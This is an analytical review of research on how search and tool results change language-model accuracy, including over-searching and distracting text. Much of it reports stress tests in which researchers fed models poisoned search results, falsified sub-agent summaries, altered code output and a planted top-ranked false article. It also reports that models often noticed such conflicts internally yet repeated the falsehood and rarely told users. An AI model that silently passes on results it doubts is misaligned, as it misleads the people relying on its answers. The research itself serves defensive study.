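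Unlike blank space, most search results are on topic. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) examined prompts with 100 distracting documents and measured how much weight models gave to the documents that contained the answer (their "attention"). When a tenth of the distracting documents were on topic but misleading, attention to the useful ones fell by 76 percent. Filtering the documents afterward usually recovered little accuracy, because even a few misleading ones caused most of the loss. This suggests that removing clearly irrelevant results from a search about non-compete clauses may not help much if two or three articles about other people's contracts remain.

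*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of five small models to see how irrelevant text impairs their answers. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1. Models convert these scores to probabilities exponentially, so Berlin's odds against any word whose score stayed the same fell to e^−1.1, or about a third, of their previous value. A longer sentence about computers lowered the score by 2.3, which cuts those odds to a tenth.

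The researchers traced part of this to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. These heads drew mainly on the question until the sentence about computers was added, then drew partly on that sentence and passed on less of what the question implied. The added sentence displaced some of the support for Berlin without contradicting it. On four other tasks, blocking about ten heads per model from attending to the added text recovered 57 percent of the accuracy lost to distracting text.

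Training affects how much a model relies on supplied text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that when the synthetic training data for long prompts contained only questions about supplied documents, the model came to rely too heavily on documents, even ones that did not contain the answer. Differences in developers' training data could be one reason why search hurt Gemini on PRBench and helped o3.

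### Stopping early and searching too long

A model might also stop reasoning once it has something that looks like an answer. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found that irrelevant text alone can shorten a model's reasoning. When they put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad math problems and graduate-level science questions, all five models they tested reasoned for less time. On the math problems, for example, Qwen3.5-27B used 16,415 reasoning tokens instead of 28,771, and its accuracy fell from 74.5 to 67.8 percent. The researchers read reasoning from several models and found no sign that the extracts had confused them, as the models noted that the text was irrelevant and moved on.

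Most of the missing reasoning was checking. On easier math problems, Qwen3-32B wrote 12.4 percent less before its first candidate answer and 36.1 percent less after it. The researchers then took reasoning that was almost finished, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue under different prompts. The model stopped within the next 64 tokens 21 percent of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46 percent of the time when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came before the problem. With the Shakespeare, it also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" about half as often or less.

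Shorter reasoning did not always reduce accuracy much. When Gemini 3 Flash had already answered an unrelated question in the same conversation, it cut its reasoning on the science questions by 74 percent but lost less than one point of accuracy. In two other models examined more closely, the accuracy losses were mostly on medium and hard problems. This is relevant to PRBench, where the search test used only the harder half of the questions. But the Shakespeare text contained no answers to the math problems, so Rodionov and colleagues did not test whether a plausible search result makes a model stop reasoning even sooner.

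Other models have the opposite problem and keep searching without reaching a conclusion. *MERRIN* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 short-answer questions that require evidence from images, video or audio on the open web. Search helped overall. Six models averaged 17.3 percent without it, 23.1 percent with their built-in search, and 33.7 percent with a custom agent that could also watch videos.

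More searching did not reliably produce better answers. Gemini's Deep Research agent was still searching after 15 minutes on 33.1 percent of the questions and never answered them. With built-in search, Google's Pro models exceeded the tool-call limit in 12.7 percent of cases and returned nothing. The smaller Flash and Lite models, which searched less persistently on hard questions, rarely had this problem.

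People were more selective. Five students answered a sample of 50 questions with 71.4 percent accuracy, using 2.9 searches per question, while the best agent averaged 9.1 searches and 40.1 percent accuracy. Of the web addresses the students consulted, 38.1 percent were on the annotators' list of correct sources, compared with 1.8 percent of those the agent came across.

Wang and colleagues then made the search progressively easier for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

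| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Open web search | 40.1% |
| Open web search, with the correct sources added to every set of results | 43.4% |
| Only the correct sources, with tools to open them | 45.5% |
| The contents of the correct sources, placed directly in the prompt | 47.7% |

Removing the other search results raised the score by two points, which would fit the idea that distracting pages do harm even when the right ones are available. But scores varied by two to four points between runs, so the gain could be due to chance. The last step is also relevant because, according to the researchers, the agent did not always open the correct sources and sometimes relied on titles and snippets. This is a more direct example of stopping at something plausible.

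Giving the model perfect sources added only 7.6 points in total, and it still got more than half the questions wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning limits the model more than search does. That conclusion is fair if "reasoning" includes reading the evidence correctly, which on these questions often means counting objects in a video or finding the right moment in it. Even the students' most common mistake was a wrong count. Legal questions involve little work of this kind, so the result doesn't show how well a model would argue from a perfect set of cases.

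### The comparison with VisualToolBench

Scale AI wrote that its PRBench findings were similar to those from its earlier benchmark, VisualToolBench. *Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisualToolBench, which has 1,204 tasks involving photographs and other images. Many of the images are rotated, blurred or badly framed, so a model has to crop or enhance them. The model can also use web search, a calculator and a Python interpreter.

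Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* reports results that look similar to PRBench's. Without tools, GPT-5's performance dropped by 11 to 14 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's improved by 2.7 percent. Gemini was also the model that search hurt most on PRBench. On VTB, o3 made 16,116 tool calls, about 13 per task, but did worse than GPT-5, which made 10,212.

However, between 70 and 82 percent of the failures came from misreading an image, which is a different problem from letting sources crowd out an argument. Scale AI says in its account of the benchmark that the models' core reasoning was not the main problem. VisualToolBench is therefore evidence that models differ in how well they use tools, and perhaps that Gemini 2.5 Pro used them badly, but not that over-reliance on sources was the reason. Gemini's 2.7 percent improvement is also small enough to be chance.

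Tool use can also add steps without changing accuracy much. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that several image-reading agents were about as accurate without their tools as with them. In one example, an agent took several extra steps to identify the material of a glove in a photo of street food, while a model without tools got it right on the first try.

### Other reasons search could lower scores

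Gemini's finance score is the only PRBench result that clearly falls with search under the more cautious assumptions about chance. An explanation that fits one model in one field need not apply to search in general.

Gemini may have received poor search results. If it used them and its answers got worse, that still counts as over-reliance, but the remedy would be a better search engine. Better results would help much less if the model failed to apply what it found.

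The system that lets a model call tools can also lower its scores. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured this by adding the parts of such a system one at a time. Using only reasoning, GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7 percent of a set of grade-school math problems, most of which contained distracting text. Requiring the format used for tool calls lowered the score by 4.0 points. Adding the tool-calling procedure, with a dummy tool that returned nothing useful, lowered it by another 37.9 points. Replacing the dummy with a working calculator raised it by 27.8 points, to 76.6 percent.

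The dummy tool probably exaggerates the loss caused by the procedure, since a model that requests a calculation and gets no result is likely to make mistakes. But the overall loss is 14 points however we divide it. The distracting text did not cause this loss, because the loss was even larger, at 17.8 points, on the original problems. On questions that required finding facts in a set of passages, the three models lost only 0.6 to 2.5 points, so the loss may be smaller for search than for calculation.

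A more specific possibility is that Gemini returned some empty answers, which score zero on PRBench. If it had returned nothing on 12.7 percent of the finance questions, the rate for the newer Pro models on MERRIN, and search had not affected its other answers, its score would have dropped from 0.266 to 0.232, which is more than half the loss. Repeated attempts should have reduced failures, but Akyürek and colleagues do not report how many remained.

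Gemini may also have reasoned for less time. The researchers set o3, GPT-5 and Grok to high reasoning effort and gave Claude a budget of about 32,000 tokens. They let Gemini 2.5 Pro decide how long to reason, after finding that a fixed budget didn't consistently improve its results. If search results shorten reasoning as the Shakespeare text did, Gemini might be more affected. This is speculative, because the other models could also stop early, and the researchers did not publish how long any model reasoned with search.

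Finally, the judge may treat the two kinds of answer differently. If a model answered the question about the 3 percent stake in passing, halfway through a summary of the third article, a lawyer might notice but o4-mini might miss it. Poor organization would then lower the score even though the answer contained all the required points. In the study of tool-induced myopia, GPT-5 may likewise have favored math solutions that derive every step because they look more complete than ones that quote a program's output.

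### How to tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would be PRBench scores with search on and off, broken down by rubric category. The researchers have already assigned every criterion to a category and published category scores for the best models without tools. If they kept the answers and grades from the search test, they could calculate this breakdown without rerunning any models. The table lists the pattern each explanation predicts for the legal questions, along with a further test.

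| Explanation | Expected change with search | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports rules instead of applying them | Legal Accuracy holds steady or rises, and Application of Law to the Facts falls | Have the model draft its argument before it searches |
| The prompt is too long | Application falls most on questions with the most retrieved text | Have the model answer from short notes on the same pages |
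| The model stops reasoning early | Application falls, and reasoning is shorter | Compare search results with irrelevant text of the same length |
| Search results are poor | Legal Accuracy falls, and penalties for irrelevant material rise | Give the model sources chosen by an expert |
| Answers are empty | Every category loses credit in about the same proportion | Count the empty answers |
| The judge misses scattered points | Scores fall although the answers contain the points | Have experts grade both sets of answers without knowing which used search |
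| Chance | The pattern changes from run to run | Repeat the test several times |

Several explanations predict a fall in the Application category, so the breakdown would narrow the possible causes but not identify one. Having the model write a draft before it searches would be particularly informative. In the engineer's case, the model would first work out from memory that the outcome depends on the sale of her shares and the size of her stake, then search for cases on those two points. If the final answer is better than one written after an ordinary search with the same pages, then it matters whether the model forms its argument before or after reading its sources. If both answers are equally poor, the content of the pages or the length of the prompt would be a more likely cause.

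## Why do models repeat what a search returns, even when they knew better?

Models tend to repeat a false search result when it is plausible and the other results agree with it. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, fourteen models repeated a planted falsehood in 68 percent of the runs in which a search returned it. On questions they answered correctly without search, the rate was still 56 percent. Some models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning, but few told the user about it. Trusting search is usually sensible because the web contains more information than a model does, so it is hard to get a model to reject false results without also rejecting true ones.

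### When a search result contradicts the model

A knowledge conflict arises when a search result contradicts the answer a model would have given from its training alone. Suppose a model has learned that California voids most non-compete agreements, and a search returns a page stating that California enforces them. The model has to decide whether it is more likely that the page is wrong or that the legislature changed the law after the model's training ended.

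*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether six models would keep their own answer or follow a supplied document. Each of the 1,294 questions came with a document containing either the correct answer or an altered one. When only GPT-4o's own answer was right, it still followed the document 60.8 percent of the time. When only the document was right, GPT-4o followed it 90.3 percent of the time. In the same two situations, Claude Opus followed the wrong document only 31.3 percent of the time and the correct one 90.1 percent, so a model can reject many false documents and still use correct ones.

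Models were much more likely to repeat a document's claim when it was plausible. GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 20 mg, while the original document gave 30 mg. When Wu and colleagues changed the document's figure to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg. Models were also less likely to follow a document when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer.

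### Adoption and override

Yang and colleagues extended this work to models that call tools themselves. They report two rates:

adoption rate = runs whose final answer repeats the falsehood ÷ runs in which a tool returned it

override rate = the same fraction, counting only questions the model answers correctly without the tool

A question counts as one the model answers correctly if it was right in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

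Only the override rate establishes over-reliance, because it covers only questions the model could have answered better. Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions and each repeat 60 falsehoods. The first repeats 50 on questions it can't answer and 10 on questions it can, so its override rate is 10/50, or 20 percent. The second repeats 20 on questions it can't answer and 40 on questions it can, so its override rate is 40/50, or 80 percent. Both have an adoption rate of 60 percent, but the second is far worse at using what it knows.

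The adoption rate can also include errors that the tool did not cause. Some of the planted falsehoods were answers that used to be correct, such as Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany. A model whose training ended while Scholz was in office might name him without searching, and the run would count as adoption. The run would not count toward the override rate, because the model would have failed the question without search.

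### How the researchers falsified the tools

In the web search test, the models answered 418 short factual questions and wrote their own queries. A language model rewrote the results of every search, replacing the correct answer with a false one, so the models could not find the correct answer by searching again.

The second tool was a sub-agent, another language model to which the first delegated the task of summarizing one of 45 scientific papers and novels. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. For example, in the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, they replaced attention with convolution.

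The third tool was a code interpreter (the researchers call it a code executor), which the models used for 300 arithmetic problems. The program ran normally, but the researchers changed every number o in its output to

o′ = s × o × r or o′ = s × o ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100

For plausible errors, p was between 1 and 100. The sign s was +1 for half the problems and −1 for the other half. If the true output was 100 and p was 20, the model would see 120, 83.33, −120 or −83.33. The same change applied to every program the model ran for that problem, so the model could have detected the fault by printing a number it already knew.

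The table gives the results for plausible falsehoods, in percent.

| Model | Search, adoption | Search, override | Sub-agent, adoption | Sub-agent, override | Code, adoption | Code, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 75.7 | 66.4 | 38.6 | 21.4 | 37.9 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 57.7 | 44.1 | 35.5 | 22.7 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.9 | 75.2 | 42.2 | 21.5 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
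| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 63.1 | 38.5 | 32.5 | 24.0 | 39.4 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 41.1 | 21.3 | 36.4 | 23.4 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.0 | 30.0 | 45.4 | 30.2 | 23.8 | 20.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0 | 48.6 | 22.5 | 14.1 | 20.4 | 14.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 78.9 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 49.0 | 21.0 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.0 | 66.0 | 23.9 | 19.1 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.4 | 76.4 | 40.5 | 31.3 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
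| gpt-oss-120b | 77.2 | 69.6 | 28.6 | 14.4 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81.4 | 74.9 | 54.9 | 33.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 33.8 | 48.4 | 42.8 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.7 | 59.1 | 49.9 | 37.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Average | 68.0 | 56.4 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The models were less likely to repeat a false search result when they knew the answer. They repeated 68.0 percent of falsehoods overall (the adoption rate) and 56.4 percent on questions they could answer correctly without search (the override rate). Since they could answer about 55 percent of the questions without search, they must have repeated roughly 82 percent of falsehoods on the rest. With the code interpreter, knowing the answer made little difference. The four GPT models solved 85 to 94 percent of the arithmetic problems on their own, yet repeated the false number on about half or more of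 those problems.

A model with a low override rate for one tool may have a higher rate for another. Muse Glimmer had the lowest override rate with code but an above-average one with search. Reasoning before answering lowered both Qwen models' adoption rates with all three tools, but not their override rates with the sub-agent.

The researchers also ran the search test on four stronger models, using 90 questions and a single attempt in each condition. The override rates were 33.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 34.9 for Grok 4.6, 36.5 for GPT-5.4 and 40.0 for Claude Opus 4.8. All four rates are lower than the average in the table but higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash's 21.3 percent. With so few questions, the differences among the four mean little.

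Models repeated cruder falsehoods less often. When the search results gave an answer to a different question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, models repeated it 12.6 percent of the time. They repeated invented names and wildly implausible numbers 36.9 percent of the time, perhaps because an unfamiliar name at least looks like an answer. In arithmetic, they repeated 56.3 percent of false numbers with the right sign and 14.7 percent with the wrong sign.

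### Noticing a conflict without telling the user

Some models repeated falsehoods that they had already questioned in their reasoning. When the two Qwen thinking models repeated a false number from the code interpreter, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9 and 96.0 percent of cases and included the correct value in 73.0 and 64.2 percent. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a conflict in only 4.1 percent of such cases, but OpenAI provides summaries of its models' reasoning, which may omit such remarks. Remarks about rounding and failed programs also counted as conflicts, so the Qwen conflict rates somewhat overstate how often those models questioned the number itself.

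Across search and code, models warned the user in 4.2 percent of the answers that repeated a falsehood. Muse Glimmer gave about two-thirds of those warnings, and the other thirteen models warned the user in 1.5 percent of theirs. A lawyer reading an answer without a warning would have no reason to check it, even if the model had worked out the correct answer.

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of the conflict inside three models. A simple classifier, given the models' internal activity just after the code interpreter's first result, could distinguish true results from false ones almost perfectly, even though the models had accepted both. The classifier may have detected something as simple as a wrong sign, but the models apparently still had information that they did not use.

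### Does it matter that the text came from a tool?

Greater trust in tools does not seem to explain why models repeat false search results. Six models repeated 75.4 percent of falsehoods from their own searches, 77.4 percent from results pasted in by the user, and 82.7 percent from results placed in the prompt as background, as in RAG. The source mattered much more for calculations, where the models repeated 40.2 percent of false numbers from the code interpreter, but only 1.8 percent when the user supplied the number and 3.8 percent when it appeared as background text in the prompt.

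The instructions may explain the difference for calculations. The prompt told the models to use the code interpreter to solve the problem, so a model that ignored its output would arguably have disobeyed. When a user merely mentioned a number, the model could do the arithmetic itself.

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 5 on the artificial task of reporting the color code assigned to an item. In the first two experiments, the model repeated a false code from a tool result in 21 of 48 trials, but never when the code came from an earlier assistant message. In the third, the prompt introduced two records and instructed the model to inspect both. The model then repeated the false code in 57 of 60 trials when a tool result contained it and in all 60 when ordinary text did. Whether the prompt presents text as relevant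 evidence may therefore matter more than whether a tool supplied it. The model could not have known the codes beforehand, so the experiments did not test whether it would abandon a correct answer it already knew.

### The top result and agreement among sources

On the real web, a false page usually appears alongside true ones. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether models can tell them apart by building four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. They removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, then placed one false article at the top of the first set of search results and left all the accurate articles available.

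With the false article added, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, and o3's from 48.4 to 16.7 percent. GPT-5 made about as many tool calls as before (6.61 versus 6.45), and the models remained highly confident. People using the same search tool scored 98 percent without the false article and 93 percent with it, although that was a small sample from one of the worlds.

Shah and Ozgur suggest that models anchor on the top result, treating its rank as a sign of reliability. They call this a hypothesis, and they did not test the false top article in a lower position. Models might have preferred it at any rank because of its content. The researchers had it written for the topic of the question, with invented statistics and studies, while the true answer was spread over several articles.

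Models did better when the false documents were cruder and did not agree with each other. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one new document for each query. They could make the documents irrelevant, false or untrustworthy-looking. They tested twelve systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus. HotpotQA questions cover facts found in Wikipedia, many of which models know. Models can almost never answer BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory.

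GPT-5-mini at medium reasoning effort answered 60 percent of the HotpotQA questions correctly even when every document was false, compared with about 66 percent without search, so it evidently kept most of what it knew. One sample document described Debussy as a Baroque musician who refused to use orchestral color, a claim much easier to reject than the name of the previous chancellor. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the systems had little knowledge of their own to use, accuracy dropped almost to zero.

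False documents on the right subject were harder to reject than irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, an open research model, answered 33.8 percent of the questions incorrectly when all its documents were irrelevant and 59.1 percent when they were all false.

### Trusting search is often right

One objection to these tests is that a model should usually rely on a search result over its own memory, because the web is more current and covers far more. Results from Yang and colleagues support this. Six of the models they tested answered 94.2 percent of the questions correctly when searches returned true information, compared with an average of 52.7 percent without search.

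We can estimate how unreliable search would have to be before these models did better without it. Suppose that a share f of searches return only a plausible falsehood. The models repeat 75.4 percent of such falsehoods, so they answer at most 24.6 percent of those questions correctly. Their overall accuracy with search is then at most

94.2 × (1 − f) + 24.6 × f

This equals 52.7 when f is about 0.60. If the models got every falsified question wrong, the break-even point would be 0.44. Either way, at least 44% of searches would have to return only falsehoods, which is very unlikely for ordinary factual questions.

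Too much suspicion of sources can also lower accuracy. In one condition, Rousseau and colleagues supplied accurate documents that looked like clickbait from disreputable websites. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, ignored the warning signs and scored 79.0 percent, almost the same as with respectable-looking documents. GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort fell from 63.2 to 33.0 percent, mostly because it kept searching until it reached the limit of 100 calls.

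The web being more up to date does not fully justify the models' deference to search, though. If they deferred because facts change, they should have abandoned correct answers much less often when the facts can't change. But the override rate was 53.9 percent for questions whose answers never change, close to the 56.1 percent for those whose answers change quickly. Even when a model is right to prefer the web, it can tell the user that its own answer was different.

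### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt. The first told the model to compare the returned result with its prior knowledge, the second to verify a conflicting result with a different search or calculation, and the third to disclose conflicts to the user. The table gives averages for six models, in percent.

| Instruction | Search, accuracy with true returns | Search, adoption | Sub-agent, accuracy with true returns | Sub-agent, adoption | Code, adoption |
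|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 75.4 | 68.1 | 39.0 | 40.2 |
| Compare | 90.9 | 67.6 | 63.7 | 29.3 | 31.2 |
| Verify | 94.2 | 70.0 | 69.9 | 35.2 | 30.4 |
| Disclose | 93.3 | 72.0 | 66.4 | 38.0 | 38.6 |

The researchers recommend the verification instruction because it lowered adoption with all three tools without reducing accuracy. The instruction to compare results with prior knowledge lowered search adoption further, but it reduced accuracy by 3.3 points when the search results were true. Nearly all of that loss came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7 to 71.5 percent, while no other model lost more than a point. In the falsified condition, the same instruction roughly halved the share of questions on which Qwen received the false answer, so Qwen probably began answering from memory instead of searching.

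Part of the improvement with search is an artifact, because the instructions also changed which questions exposed a model to a falsehood. On questions where a model saw the falsehood both with and without the instruction, the instruction to verify lowered adoption of the falsehood by 4.0 points, and the instruction to compare lowered it by 5.3. But the test gave verification little chance to work, since every follow-up search returned the same falsehood. When Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a reliable tool for checking the codes, the model used it in all 144 trials and never repeated a false code. An instruction to verify may help more on the real web, where a second search can find a better source.

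Reliability labels did little to stop models from repeating falsehoods. When every search result was labeled low-reliability and the prompt told models to take the label into account, they still repeated 70.3 percent of the falsehoods, compared with 74.9 percent when the label was high-reliability. Labels without that instruction had no clear effect.

Further training was no more successful. The best result came from training Qwen3-30B on 327 pairs of responses, one that resisted a false return and one that repeated it. Its adoption of false returns fell from 83.1 to 78.4 percent, but its accuracy with true returns also fell, from 92.8 to 91.1 percent. Training gpt-oss-20b on examples of successful searches made it worse on both measures. These training runs were small, so they are weak evidence of what a developer could achieve with far more data.

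The researchers also adjusted the models' internal activity while the models were answering. With a mild adjustment, Qwen3-30B adopted false calculations 45 percent of the time, down from 58 percent. The strongest adjustment lowered the rate to 3 percent, but the model could then no longer solve most problems, even when the calculations were correct.

### From short facts to legal and financial arguments

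These results apply most directly to the short facts within a professional answer, such as a filing deadline, a capital requirement or whether a higher court has overturned a decision. If one of these facts is false, any conclusion that depends on it can be wrong too. In another test, Yang and colleagues had six models look up a fact and use it in a calculation. Accuracy was above 98 percent when both tools worked and between 20 and 26 percent when both returned false results.

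A lawyer who asks a model about a long judgment may get an answer based on another model's summary. The closest test used multiple-choice questions about long texts that the models had not seen. A sub-agent read each text and gave them a report. When one decisive sentence in the report was false, the override rate was 91.9 percent. That figure overstates the problem, because the models were right only 40.3 percent of the time without the report, and some of those answers were lucky guesses. It was also reasonable for them to trust a report from a model that had read the text. But a model that advises a client from a summary would not have read the original either.

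In practice, when a code interpreter returns a wrong number, the cause is usually a mistake in the program. In the earlier loan example, a model that overlooks the interest-only period calculates a payment of $2,398.20 instead of $2,000. That answer is about 20 percent too high but has the right sign, so it resembles the falsehoods that models repeated most often.

A tool's output can also be accurate and still mislead a model that reads too much into it. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash used a tool that does not check whether events are physically possible, then treated its approval as proof that the evidence was consistent. The legal equivalent would be to confirm that a case exists and conclude from that alone that it supports the client.

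The override rates can't explain the losses on PRBench, because those search results weren't falsified and nobody knows how often they contained plausible errors. If 5 percent of searches on points a model already knew returned only a plausible falsehood, an override rate of 56.4 percent would make it get about three of every hundred such points wrong. The override rate could be lower when accurate pages appear alongside the false one, but results from Shah and Ozgur's invented worlds suggest that accurate pages don't help much if the false page comes first.

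Legal arguments are also harder to classify as true or false. Suppose the California engineer's model has learned that the sale-of-business exception can cover a small shareholder, but it finds a post by a blogger who claims that the exception covers only majority owners. If the model tells her that she is free to take the job, the post has overridden what the model had learned. If it explains the exception, mentions the blogger's view and says why a court would probably reject it, the same post has made the advice more complete. A test that checks only for a false value in a one-line answer cannot credit the second answer for this.

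## Do models search when they need not, and what does it cost?

Models often search unnecessarily, which usually wastes time and money more than it hurts accuracy. In a test where half the questions had no answer, search raised accuracy on the answerable half by 13 percentage points but made models somewhat less likely to say that the other half had no answer. On prompts from everyday conversations, search mostly improved answers when models chose to use it. Researchers have trained small models to search a third less often, but this lowered accuracy by about two points.

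### When a search is worth making

Let p₀ be the chance that a model answers correctly from memory, p₁ its chance after searching, V the value of a correct answer, and c the cost of the search in money and delay. The search pays when

(p₁ − p₀) × V > c

The risk that search misleads the model is already part of p₁, which can be lower than p₀. Because p₁ can't exceed 1, the gain from searching is at most 1 − p₀. A model therefore has to judge how much it knows before it can decide whether to search.

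Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of advising the California engineer correctly from memory and a 90 percent chance after searching. If wrong advice would cost her $5,000, the search is worth $500 to her and costs a few cents. If she asks who founded Apple, the model is almost certain to be right from memory, so searching would gain her almost nothing. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* acknowledges that legal research demands exhaustive coverage, so the concept of over-searching applies less there than in casual conversation.

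Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had seven models describe 500 people, places and things that users had mentioned in real chats. Each model did this first without search, then with mandatory search, then with the choice of whether to search. When gpt-oss-120b had to search every time, 44 percent of its 350 weak or middling descriptions became more accurate, but 32 percent of its 150 nearly perfect ones became less accurate. Some of that decline is probably chance, because a nearly perfect score can fall much further than it can rise.

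GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 out of 1 without search, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it chose to search on 32 percent of the items. Picking the better of its answers with and without search for each item would have given 0.94, using the search answer on 39 percent of items. GPT-5.5 therefore searched about as often as it should have, but apparently on many of the wrong items. A rule that decides whether to search before answering could not reach 0.94, though, because picking the better answer afterward also benefits from chance differences between the two answers.

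### Questions that have no answer

Search can't supply an answer that doesn't exist. To test what models do in that case, researchers at Apple and Duke University built a set of 1,188 questions for the paper *Over-Searching*. Half are unanswerable. Some of these ask about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The answerable questions are similar in length and subject. On an unanswerable question, a model gets credit for abstaining, which includes saying that nobody knows or asking what the user meant.

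Nine models answered the questions with and without a tool that searched Wikipedia. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct answers, no search | Correct answers, search | Correct abstentions, no search | Correct abstentions, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5 | 71.7 | 53.5 | 47.6 |
| o4-mini | 62.5 | 73.2 | 52.3 | 49.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2 | 72.5 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7 | 72.1 | 52.8 | 52.5 |
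| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 62.2 | 72.8 | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0 | 54.2 | 60.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.3 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 71.3 | 52.0 | 48.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 56.1 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports that search improved answer accuracy by 24.0 percent, from 55.5 to 68.8, and reduced abstention accuracy by 12.8 percent, from 54.7 to 47.7. These are relative changes, equal to a gain of 13.3 percentage points and a loss of 7.0. The 54.7 looks like an error, because the nine scores in that column average 53.6, which would make the loss 5.9 points.

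Hermes3-3B, a small model, accounts for more than half of that fall. The other eight models lost 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 gained slightly. So search made most models only slightly less likely to abstain.

Search would also have to meet a great many unanswerable questions before it did more harm than good. If a share u of questions have no answer, the average gains and losses balance when

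13.3 × (1 − u) = 5.9 × u

which gives u = 0.69. This treats every mistake as equally bad, and a lawyer might not. A confident answer on a point that no court has settled can do a client more harm than an "I don't know" on a point that one has.

Models abstain less with search partly because few of the documents they find indicate that a question has no answer. An LLM judge sorted the search results for unanswerable questions into documents that seemed to support an answer and documents that indicated there was none. Only 13 to 22 percent of the results indicated there was none, because people mostly write about what is known. Six models abstained 89 to 99 percent of the time when they saw only documents indicating that there was no answer, and 16 to 20 percent of the time when they saw only documents that seemed to support one. Some of that difference may come from the questions, since the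 most obviously unanswerable ones probably attract more pages that point this out.

Abstention also depended on the source and the conversation. Six models abstained correctly 46.5 percent of the time when searching the open web and 50.2 percent with an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini abstained less after a run of answerable questions in the same conversation, but not after a run of unanswerable ones. Raising o4-mini's reasoning setting from lowest to highest had little effect, with its abstention rate falling from 46.6 to 45.4 percent.

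### What each correct answer costs

The researchers measure efficiency with tokens per correctness, the average cost of a correct response:

tokens per correctness = Σ (g + 0.25x + 500s) ÷ number of correct responses

For each question, the model writes g tokens, reads x tokens, and runs s searches. A correct abstention counts as a correct response.

Suppose a model answers ten questions without search, reading 400 tokens and writing 200 for each. If each token read counts as a quarter of a token written, each question uses 200 + 100 = 300 units. If five answers are correct, the model uses 3,000/5, or 600, units per correct answer. With one search per question, the model reads 2,000 more tokens each time and the search itself counts as 500 units, so each question uses 200 + 600 + 500 = 1,300. If seven answers are now correct, the model uses 13,000/7, or about 1,857, units per correct answer.

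Although the measure tripled, the searches were not necessarily wasteful. They used 10,000 more tokens in total and produced two more correct answers, or 5,000 tokens per extra correct answer. At the researchers' assumed price of $0.60 per million tokens, each one cost 0.3 cents.

The charge of 500 tokens per search also looks too low. The researchers base it on a price of $5 per thousand searches, but at $0.60 per million tokens, that is equivalent to about 8,300 tokens per search. With that correction, each extra correct answer in the example costs just under 3 cents. The engineer would pay that, but a company answering a billion questions a day would want to avoid unnecessary searches.

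In the main test, search doubled the average tokens per correctness from 382 to 765. When models searched a noisy collection of web pages that excluded Wikipedia, the figure was 3.6 times as high as when they searched current Wikipedia, because they kept looking for something useful. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, which is built for long investigations, used about 38,900 tokens per correctness.

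In a separate test of o4-mini, accuracy over both kinds of question rose from 57.4 percent with no searches to 59.9 percent with a limit of one search and 60.9 percent with a limit of three. It rose no higher, even with a limit of 19, while tokens per correctness nearly doubled from 4,661 to 9,120.

The researchers also estimated how many searches were unnecessary by cutting each successful run short and checking whether the model would still have been right. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70 percent more than needed, but only about one extra search for every four questions.

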